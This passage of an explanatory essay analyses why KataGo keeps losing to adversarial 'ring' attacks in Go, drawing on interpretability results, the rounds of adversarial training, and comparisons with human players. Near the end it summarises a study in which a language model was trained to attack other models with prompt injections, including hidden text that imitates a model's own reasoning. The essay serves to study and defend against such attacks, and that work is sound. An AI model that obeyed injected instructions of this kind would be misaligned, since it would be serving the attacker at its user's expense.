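A third view is that the word "understanding" confuses the question. Understanding comes in degrees, and nobody has an agreed test for whether a Go program knows something, so it may be more useful to list the kinds of position to which its skill carries over. Tseng and colleagues use a standard of this sort, calling a program "human robust" if opponents can't make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. Researchers can test this without settling what goes on inside the program. But a list covers only the positions someone has tried. To predict how KataGo will do in a new kind of position, it helps to know what it has learned.

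### Where the errors fall

If KataGo relied only on a collection of cues, it should make mistakes, including simple ones, in all sorts of unfamiliar positions. If it has a sound method that fails in certain cases, it should make simple mistakes in only a few kinds of position and play well in the rest.

KataGo's known errors mostly fall into clusters. In Lantz's *go lives*, a member of an online computer Go group that collects positions KataGo gets wrong, for it to train on, says that its misreadings of life and death usually occur in very complicated positions. Humans make mistakes in such positions too. Trained adversaries can exploit any weakness they find, simple or complicated, but Tseng and colleagues report that most of their reliable attacks were variations on the ring.

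However, this is partly because Tseng and colleagues usually started with an adversary that could already capture rings, so further training unsurprisingly produced more ring attacks. When they started with an earlier version that did not yet rely on rings, the adversary learned the gift attack instead.

There is also evidence that KataGo's network misjudges liberties more widely. Wang and colleagues note that in the original adversary's earlier attack, before it settled on rings, most of the huge groups it captured were not rings. They also found that early KataGo networks without search misjudged liberties in a variety of positions. Search was enough to stop the earlier attack, but the ring is probably the worst case of a broader weakness, and Wu's account of a single hole is too simple a description of the network without search.

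### What one stone and a little new data can change

A player who relied on the general look of a position should evaluate it almost the same way after one stone changes. But in the broken-ring comparisons, KataGo's evaluation could swing from one side to the other when a ring closed. So the network must be sensitive to how stones connect, even though it misjudges one kind of connection. This fits Wu's account well.

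In the game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo's ring was still missing a stone when KataGo overlooked its last chance to save it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network treats such a group as a ring anyway. This could still be compatible with Wu's account, because Go players regard two groups as connected if the opponent can't cut them apart, even when the stones don't touch yet. A network that had learned this would probably add up liberties across the gap.

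The pointless stones that Lan and colleagues added could also swing KataGo's estimate, although they didn't close a ring or save a group. These errors are harder to excuse, because a player who knew what made each stone important would have ignored the added ones. At least some of KataGo's judgement does seem to rest on cues that usually work.

The views also differ over how quickly new examples should help. If KataGo is making a single counting error, training on a few rings should fix it everywhere, but that training would help much less if KataGo had to learn each kind of ring separately.

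KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions in December 2022. Just before this, the original adversary won all 50 of its games against a KataGo network that used 200 visits per move. About five months later, it won none of 400 against a successor that also used search. That is a large effect from such a small share of games, but it took a lot of practice by human standards. The successor had trained on about 973 million samples since the change, and at 0.08%, several hundred thousand of them would have come from ring games.

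Tseng and colleagues found that programs trained to resist one ring attack could still lose to another with a ring of a different size or location, or a differently shaped group inside it. Humans find these differences subtle and the defence hardly any harder. This is evidence against the weakness being a single error that the network can correct once, although the network does learn something from each kind of ring.

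KataGo handles most ordinary fights well, including those with a surrounded group and a broken ring. It also resists ring attacks close to the ones in its training, but not ring attacks in general. Listing where the skill transfers is more informative than a yes or no on whether KataGo understands groups, though it doesn't explain why the skill stops where it does. Some researchers have looked for the explanation inside the network.

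### What changes inside KataGo when a ring closes

Each layer of a neural network produces numbers called activations as it processes a position. In the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, most layers have 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The team compared these numbers in pairs of almost identical positions, one with a closed ring and one without.

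The researchers built one pair by hand and took another from a game between a team member and KataGo. In both, the ring was already dead. They based a third pair, in which the ring was safe, on one of the adversary's games. In each of these pairs, they changed a stone or two to open the ring without changing the fate of any group or the best moves. As a control, they made a fourth pair in which the ring was already broken on both boards, so the change should not have mattered.

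At layer 26, about 60% of the way through the network, two or three channels changed strongly across the whole board when a dead ring was closed instead of open. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels changed less for the safe ring and showed nothing unusual in the control, so the effect seems to depend on the closed ring, not just on any change of stones.

The team also compared nine successive versions of KataGo on the same ring position. The last two had trained on ring positions. The networks were similar up to about layer 11, after which the newest began to diverge from the version the team had attacked. The gap became especially clear around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, the channels that differed most were the same ones that had stood out before. Training on rings had changed them in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

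KataGo's network consistently responds differently to closed and open rings, and the difference is concentrated in a few channels, so it is hard to say that the network doesn't represent rings in any sense. However, it may not be able to use this representation to judge the ring correctly, which is probably what Tseng and colleagues meant.

These channels could also just encode the network's estimate of who is winning. Their values change all over the board at once, which looks more like a summary of the game than a description of a particular shape. Wang and colleagues also found that the direction of the change depended on whose turn it was, as it would if the channels represented the position from the point of view of the player to move. KataGo wrongly changes its estimate of who is winning when a dead ring closes, so channels that encoded this estimate would change then too, but not in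 the control. The safe ring is some evidence against this explanation, since KataGo should have judged the same player to be winning on both boards and the channels still differed. But the signal was weaker there, and KataGo's confidence may have changed a little.

The comparisons also don't show that the channels cause the mistake. A better test would be to copy the channels' values from the position with the broken ring into the position with the closed ring and check whether KataGo's evaluation improved. Wang and colleagues suggest trying such interventions at layer 26, but they don't report any. They also warn that the channels may not be the source of the problem, because the networks start to differ several layers earlier.

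Wu's account predicts more specifically that some of the activations should track the number of liberties, and that they should be roughly right for a horseshoe but too high for a ring. Wang and colleagues didn't work out what the channels stand for, so their results don't test this. The timing is compatible with Wu's account, because by layer 26 information could have travelled about 50 points, enough to go round a ring of 20 stones more than twice. But many other judgements that depend on the whole board would also appear late.

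### Concepts and look-ahead in other game networks

Other programs provide better evidence that these networks can learn more than surface cues. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's activations contain concepts that human chess players use, such as king safety and threats of checkmate. For each concept, they fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict it from the activations. Many concepts became much easier to predict as AlphaZero trained, even though it had never seen a human game.

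A probe can find information that the network never uses, so this doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses information about king safety to choose its moves. *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* (Du, 2023) goes further by identifying a small set of components that affect how Leela Zero judges ladders and confirming their role by changing their activations. So a Go network can have specialized components for a concept that players would recognize. But Leela Zero still misjudges rings, so having such components for one tactic doesn't guarantee having them for another.

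In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network looks ahead when it picks a move without tree search. In puzzles that the network solved, disturbing the activations on squares that would matter later in the winning line damaged its answer unusually badly. A probe could also predict the network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The network had apparently computed part of the continuation before choosing its first move.

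Russell co-wrote that paper, so his Senate testimony shouldn't be read as saying that such programs only match surface patterns. Neural networks can look ahead and still fail outside the situations they learned from. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that the network solves, so their results don't show what it does when it fails. They also studied chess rather than Go.

Still, the evidence makes it hard to claim that a program like KataGo understands nothing. KataGo does have useful knowledge of groups, but that knowledge isn't equivalent to the rule that defines a group, because someone who can apply the rule doesn't have to learn each kind of ring separately, as KataGo does.

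### Why people avoid the trap

People learn that rule in words, usually in their first lesson. Experienced players mostly judge groups by feel, much as a neural network does. But when a large group might be in danger, they can stop and count its liberties one at a time.

Counting also saves people from looking far ahead. Suppose a white group with 21 liberties is racing a black group with 20, they share none, neither has an eye, and Black moves first. Black needs 21 moves to capture and White needs 20, so White wins on the fortieth move. A player can work this out from the two numbers alone, but a tree search without a good estimate of the outcome might have to follow the whole race to its end. Here, as in Nim, a short argument can replace an enormous amount of search.

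Explicit rules probably matter more than the quality of the games people see. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on strong players' games still lost to most ring attacks. Those games reflected human knowledge, but nobody had given the network the rule explicitly. Rings also almost never matter in the games human players watch, and this doesn't seem to hurt them.

People also practise unusual situations on purpose. Go books contain thousands of set problems, many with shapes that rarely occur in real games, and the problems often include a tempting wrong move that the reader has to refute. Self-play normally produces moves that look good to the current program, and no teacher adds such exercises. KataGo's developers in effect did this when they added ring positions to its training.

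Human players also learn from weak opponents. A beginner plays other beginners, who leave groups in danger, build pointless walls and start hopeless invasions, and has to learn how to punish these mistakes. KataGo's first games must also have contained many strange positions, but it was too weak then to judge them properly, and those games later left its training window. A human who has moved up to stronger opponents can still remember what a group with one liberty looks like.

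People can also change their play after a single loss. The KataGo-based program that Pelrine beat on KGS kept losing to the same strategy because its network stayed fixed between games. A human opponent would probably have become suspicious of rings after the second or third loss, and could have warned other players. Being able to adapt this way is a large practical advantage, but it isn't evidence that the human understood the position before the first game.

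Pelrine's experience shows that people use examples differently from programs. He said that learning the attack was "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult", according to TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*. He studied the adversary's games against one KataGo network, and *Human games* reports that he then beat a newer one that Wu had trained for a tournament. He had learned an idea that he could adapt to the new opponent. The adversary needed hundreds of millions of training steps and did much worse when the opponent changed. But Pelrine already had years of Go experience, and the adversary started from nothing, so this is not a fair comparison of how efficiently the two learn.

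### Nobody has attacked a frozen professional

The comparison between humans and KataGo is also weak because no human has ever faced an attack like the adversary's training run against frozen copies of KataGo. To test a professional the same way, someone would have to play them a million times, erase their memory after each game, and be able to get their first reaction to any position on request.

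Such an attack might well find a weakness, such as a wrong idea about one kind of position that had never lost the professional a game because ordinary opponents had no reason to go there. It's less clear that a novice-level player could use the weakness, or that it would make the professional lose most of the board. Nobody can run the experiment, but people's ability to stop and check a suspicious position should make such weaknesses rarer in them.

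Psychologists have tried something similar on a smaller scale. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people make choices in simple tasks. They then trained an adversary against this imitation, as an attacker trains against a frozen copy of KataGo, and tested the adversary on real people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options and sometimes received a reward. The adversary's goal was to make them choose a particular option, but it had to assign equally many rewards to both, so it could influence people only through when the rewards came. People chose the target option about 70% of the time. In a second task, people had to respond to one symbol and hold back when they saw another, and the adversary ordered the symbols so that people made more mistakes. In a third experiment, a game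 of trust, the adversary handled money that people had invested.

These experiments show that human choices have regularities that a trained adversary can learn and exploit, even in people it wasn't trained on. They don't show a blind spot like KataGo's, where a world-class player loses a huge group that a beginner could save. The tasks needed little expertise, in the first one participants couldn't easily tell which choice was right, and many of the effects were modest.

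Expert players also have blind spots, though milder ones. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, gave strong chess players positions with both a familiar winning method and a shorter, less familiar one. Many players found the familiar method and missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at squares that mattered for the familiar method. When that method wasn't available, they were much better at finding the shorter one.

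This resembles a search that keeps visiting the move it already rates highest. However, the chess players still had a winning move, so the mistake did them very little harm. Weaker players also weren't better at these positions in general, so an opponent couldn't have used the effect the way Pelrine used rings.

Before AlphaGo, professional Go players generally considered an early invasion at the 3-3 point a poor move, because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. They adopted it after programs played it regularly. Human players had mostly learned from one another, which had long discouraged them from exploring a good move, much as self-play can. But it took a stronger player to show them the mistake. It wasn't a blind spot by the definition used for KataGo, because a much weaker player couldn't have avoided or exploited it.

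There is good evidence that reasonably experienced players would not share KataGo's trouble with rings. Pelrine, a strong player, considered the danger obvious, and other Go players have since examined the games. A novice on the research team also beat the adversary. The rule for counting liberties gives a clear reason why people should be able to see the danger.

The claim is less certain for beginners. The adversary settled at a novice's rank on KGS, so it must have won a good share of its games against players near that level, but nobody has reported how many of those players lost a ring. Pelrine said only that someone who had played for a few months or less might find one of the saving moves. Nobody has published a test in which players of different strengths judge ring positions without a warning and under normal time limits. Many beginners would probably get some of the positions wrong,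 since they misjudge many other groups as well.

The broader claim that humans have no comparable blind spots has much less support. We know of no human weakness that is as severe, as repeatable and as easy for a weaker player to avoid, but nobody has searched for one with nearly as much access or as many games as KataGo's attackers had.

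## Can more or different training close the gaps?

If KataGo misjudges rings because self-play hardly ever produces them, it should improve once its training includes more of them. KataGo's developers have been testing this idea since December 2022, and attackers have retrained against the resulting networks three times. Tseng and colleagues then tried a much more intensive version of this training, with nine rounds of attack and defence.

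### Starting games from ring positions

KataGo's developers at first started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in the middle of a ring attack, which they wrote by hand based on the original adversary's games. When Go players online found other rings that fooled KataGo, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

These games gave KataGo only the starting positions. It still played both sides, and its own play determined who won. The games probably helped because they started close to the capture. If the capture is only a few moves away, an ordinary training search will sometimes find it, and the value network then has a correct result to learn from.

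Wu saw a clear improvement within two months. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website. The 2022 network, also playing without search, had lost every game to that adversary, so the improvement must be in the network itself.

This is good evidence that scarce data was a large part of the problem, because the developers changed less than one game in a hundred and didn't redesign the network to handle rings.

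### Retrained attackers

But the original adversary had learned to beat a different network, so its losses show only that KataGo had learned to stop that particular attack. Wang and colleagues therefore continued training the adversary against the May 2023 network. After another 168 million training steps, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but *Early adversarial training* notes that they had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

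Tseng and colleagues repeated this with two later networks, each of which had spent more than twice as long training on rings.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
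| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The table shows that a retrained attacker found a ring that worked every time, and that more search still didn't reliably protect KataGo. The rise in the attackers' win rates from 2023 to 2024 doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse, because each row has a different attacker and some found better attacks. The 17.5% also comes from only 40 games.

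Before the May 2024 test, KataGo's developers had added positions from the attacks on the December network to its training. The next attacker overcame this by making the ring bigger and more oblong. It started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed only about 290 more V100-days of training, less than 1% of what KataGo had used by then. Including its earlier training, the attacker's total was 9% of KataGo's.

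Pelrine's own games suggest that the December network was weaker than the 27% implies. When he copied the attack that the adversary had learned against that network, he failed more than 20 times before winning, with KataGo at 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training* reports that he later tried the big ring on the same network and won at 4,096 visits after only two failures. So the December network was already vulnerable to a big ring, but the adversary trained against it had learned a harder attack.

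KataGo had still learned something general. In Pelrine's big-ring game, it made an eye for its ring at move 142, although more valuable moves were available elsewhere, as if it had detected some danger. To win with the other attack, Pelrine had to fill one of the ring's liberties with a move that also threatened to capture a valuable tail of stones. KataGo let him take the tail but then missed its last chance to save the ring. Tseng and colleagues also think training on rings may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

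### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers want a strong Go program, so they devote very little of its training to rings. Tseng and colleagues cared more about robustness and were willing to lose some playing strength. They took the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked and alternated between defending it and attacking it again.

Each of the nine rounds began by training the victim, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. That is more than 200 times the share of games that KataGo initially started from positions with rings. This training stopped when the victim's win rate levelled off. The victim was then frozen, and the adversary trained against it until the adversary won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or had used up its compute budget.

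Training on whole games against an adversary is less efficient than starting from well-chosen positions, because many moves pass before the ring matters. But it doesn't require someone who knows enough Go to choose the positions, and the adversary keeps producing new ones.

The victims quickly learned to beat the adversary they were training against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. They also kept beating adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because games from all those rounds were still in their training window. But their win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played terribly by ordinary standards. The victims also stayed vulnerable when they used only a few visits.

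The team then trained a last adversary against the final victim, for longer than the previous ones. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it, along with all the earlier adversaries it was built from, took 26% as much compute as training the victim.

This last adversary also beat every earlier victim, including the fifth, sixth and eighth, which had seemed fairly secure because the adversaries trained against them did badly. Tseng and colleagues think those adversaries had got stuck during training.

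They also trained two attackers that had taken no part in the nine rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary that didn't yet rely on rings, but it learned to capture rings anyway. It won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the victim's compute. At 256 visits, it began winning most of its games sooner than the original adversary had against the undefended network.

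*Iterated adversarial training* describes how the adversary in this attack gets the victim to build its ring partly from bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. The opponent can't cut a bamboo joint, because the owner can answer a stone on either empty point by playing on the other. But answering also fills one of the ring's liberties. Near the end of the sample game, the adversary threatened two joints, and the victim connected both. Three moves after the second connection, the adversary captured the whole ring.

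The other attacker started from the finished ring-capturing adversary and won about 91% of games at 512 visits. It began its games by passing several times. A human playing White would pass in reply and win at once, because White gets extra points for moving second. One of KataGo's default settings prevented it from doing this, and turning that setting off defeats the attack. The team expects that it would have found another attack if the setting had been off during training.

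The two attacks' win rates fell to 4% and 5% against a longer search of 4,096 visits, and training them longer didn't help. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended network at that level, so the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to attack. But the 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that the protection was limited.

The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Both would still beat any human on even terms, so the lost strength would matter little if nobody could exploit the defended program, but it is harder to justify for partial protection.

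### Why each defence covers so little

The attacks look alike to a human. The inner group may be a compact diamond of four stones in one attack and a sprawling shape in another, but the defence is always to count the liberties and save the ring around it in time. The AIs, however, have to learn to defend against each kind more or less separately.

Wu thinks that any one attack is a more or less arbitrary choice from a huge number of possible ring fights. He lists some of the ways they differ:

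- The ring can be small or large, and its stones can be solidly or loosely connected.
- It can have a big eye, a small eye or none.
- The group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled.
- The ring may be racing a group outside it for liberties, only trying to make eyes of its own, or both.
- The groups can have different numbers of liberties, and some liberties take extra moves to fill.
- A ko may affect the race, and there may even be another ring inside the first.

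These variations combine into many types of fight. Suppose we distinguish three sizes of ring, two kinds of connection, three kinds of eye, three states of the inner group, three ways the ring can try to survive, and whether a ko matters. That gives 324 types, or 32,400 if the ring and the inner group can each have from 3 to 12 liberties. In late 2026 KataGo was playing about 400,000 training games a week. If 0.3% of them started from rings, it would take about six months to start one game from each of the 32,400 combinations.

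A network doesn't need to see every combination if it can generalize, as KataGo does in ordinary capturing races. But some rules of thumb that work there fail on rings, and the liberty count may not be the only one. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives the example of false eyes, which look like eyes but don't keep a group alive. An eye is normally false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. A ring can have two eyes that both look false by this rule but still be safe, because the stones on either side of one eye also touch the other. Go players call this a two-headed dragon. Wu says it can fool people at first too, but they usually understand it once someone explains it.

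Adversaries also supply very little variety. An adversary is rewarded for winning, so once it has found a ring that works, training doesn't push it to find others. The victim plays 18% of its games against this adversary and sees nearly the same attack many times. The nine rounds therefore covered few kinds of ring for so many games. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

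This also explains why attackers still win so often even though, according to Wu, KataGo now judges the vast majority of its old problem positions correctly. If KataGo judged 99.9% of the 32,400 combinations correctly, about 32 would still be wrong, and an attacker would need to be able to steer the game into only one of them.

The results fit the explanation that self-play leaves out whole lines of play, but they also show that putting a few of those lines back isn't enough, because the network mostly learns the kinds of ring it practises. Tseng and colleagues think more examples might eventually cover every kind, since defending against any one known attack takes little compute. They suggest either finding attacks much faster or getting the network to learn more from each one. Nobody has yet done either well enough to make a Go program safe from rings.

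### More varied positions and opponents

Training on a wider range of positions improves ordinary play but may still leave blind spots. In 2023, KataGo's developers trained a special network for the 9-by-9 board, starting its games from human and computer games, known blind spots, handicap positions and a large collection of openings. In some tests with varied openings, it was as much as 200 Elo points stronger than KataGo's main networks on that board. But according to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, the network probably still plays a small share of variations worse than the main networks because it has "randomly different blind spots". It had also forgotten some important corner sequences on the full-size board.

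Another option is to vary the opponents, as DeepMind did when it trained AlphaStar against a league of exploiters. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover ring attacks during training and remove the weakness without anyone knowing about it in advance. They suggest the same of DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego that aims to learn a Nash equilibrium. DeepNash worked in Stratego, whose game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. But Stratego players hide their pieces from each other, so we can't infer from that success whether the method would find a ring attack in Go.

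The largest published experiment with a dedicated attacker used language models rather than a board game. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one of OpenAI's language models to attack others. It mostly used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something the target reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it obey the attacker instead of its user. The attacker got a reward when a target obeyed, and the targets got a reward for ignoring the attack and finishing their original task.

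OpenAI calls this self-play, but the attacker and the defenders are separate models with different goals, so the method is closer to AlphaStar's exploiters than to KataGo's training. The attacker could try a message on the defender, see the result and revise the message before submitting it. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent main models.

In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the Go adversaries had. Wallace and colleagues therefore had it face many defenders at once, including some that were good at resisting different kinds of attack. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

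They then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model at the time. In one class of attack, the hidden text imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model treats it as part of that reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1. On attacks and task types they had kept out of its training, it resisted between about 50% and 89%. When GPT-Red attacked it directly in unfamiliar scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

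These results are encouraging because the improvement carried over to attacks that GPT-5.6 hadn't seen. However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could adapt its messages to GPT-5.6 during an attack, which the Go adversary can't do in the same way, but it hadn't trained further against the finished model. In Go, further training of this kind broke the defences. The May 2023 KataGo network would also have looked nearly safe if Wang and colleagues had tested it only with the original adversary. OpenAI's team says that robustness "remains far from solved".

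The experiment also doesn't show whether a group of varied victims would fix KataGo. A language model has learned from an enormous range of text before this training begins, and it can follow a general rule expressed in words, such as not to take orders from a web page. KataGo learns only from Go positions, so nobody can teach it about liberties in words. The result is still a reason to try the method in Go, because varied victims kept the attacker from repeating one trick, and repetition was a large part of the trouble in the nine rounds. Nobody has published such an experiment with rings.

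A more modest remedy is to have the program save what its search finds. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), a page of release notes, describes an optional feature from October 2025 that does this for people analysing games with KataGo. If a user steps forward through a variation until KataGo finds a move it had missed, and then steps back, the search is much more likely to find that move from the earlier position too. This could help someone study a ring they already suspect, but it does much less in a game, where nobody shows KataGo the capture before it happens.

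### KataGo in late 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since the last published attacks. Most recently, it began moving to transformers with version 1.17 in July 2026. By November, the strongest network with a reliable rating on KataGo's training site was a transformer. The developers said in September that these networks were probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems, so they may improve further.

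We can't tell from the ratings whether the new networks handle rings any better. The ratings are based on more than two million games, all between KataGo networks, which can share a weakness without exploiting it. According to the site, this may inflate the ratings slightly, and a variety of networks is used to limit rock-paper-scissors results. Shin Jinseo's match in July isn't evidence either, since he apparently didn't try a ring attack.

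No one has published a test of the current networks against ring attacks. The most recent KataGo network with a published attack is from May 2024, and it lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. The earlier experiments with other transformers gave mixed results, so we can't predict from them how the new networks would do.

The old adversaries would probably do badly against the 2026 networks, which come from a run that has included ring positions for years. A newly trained adversary would probably still find a ring that beats them, because that has happened with every defended network so far. But this is a guess, because the new networks have a different design and much more training, and two and a half years is a long time in KataGo's development.
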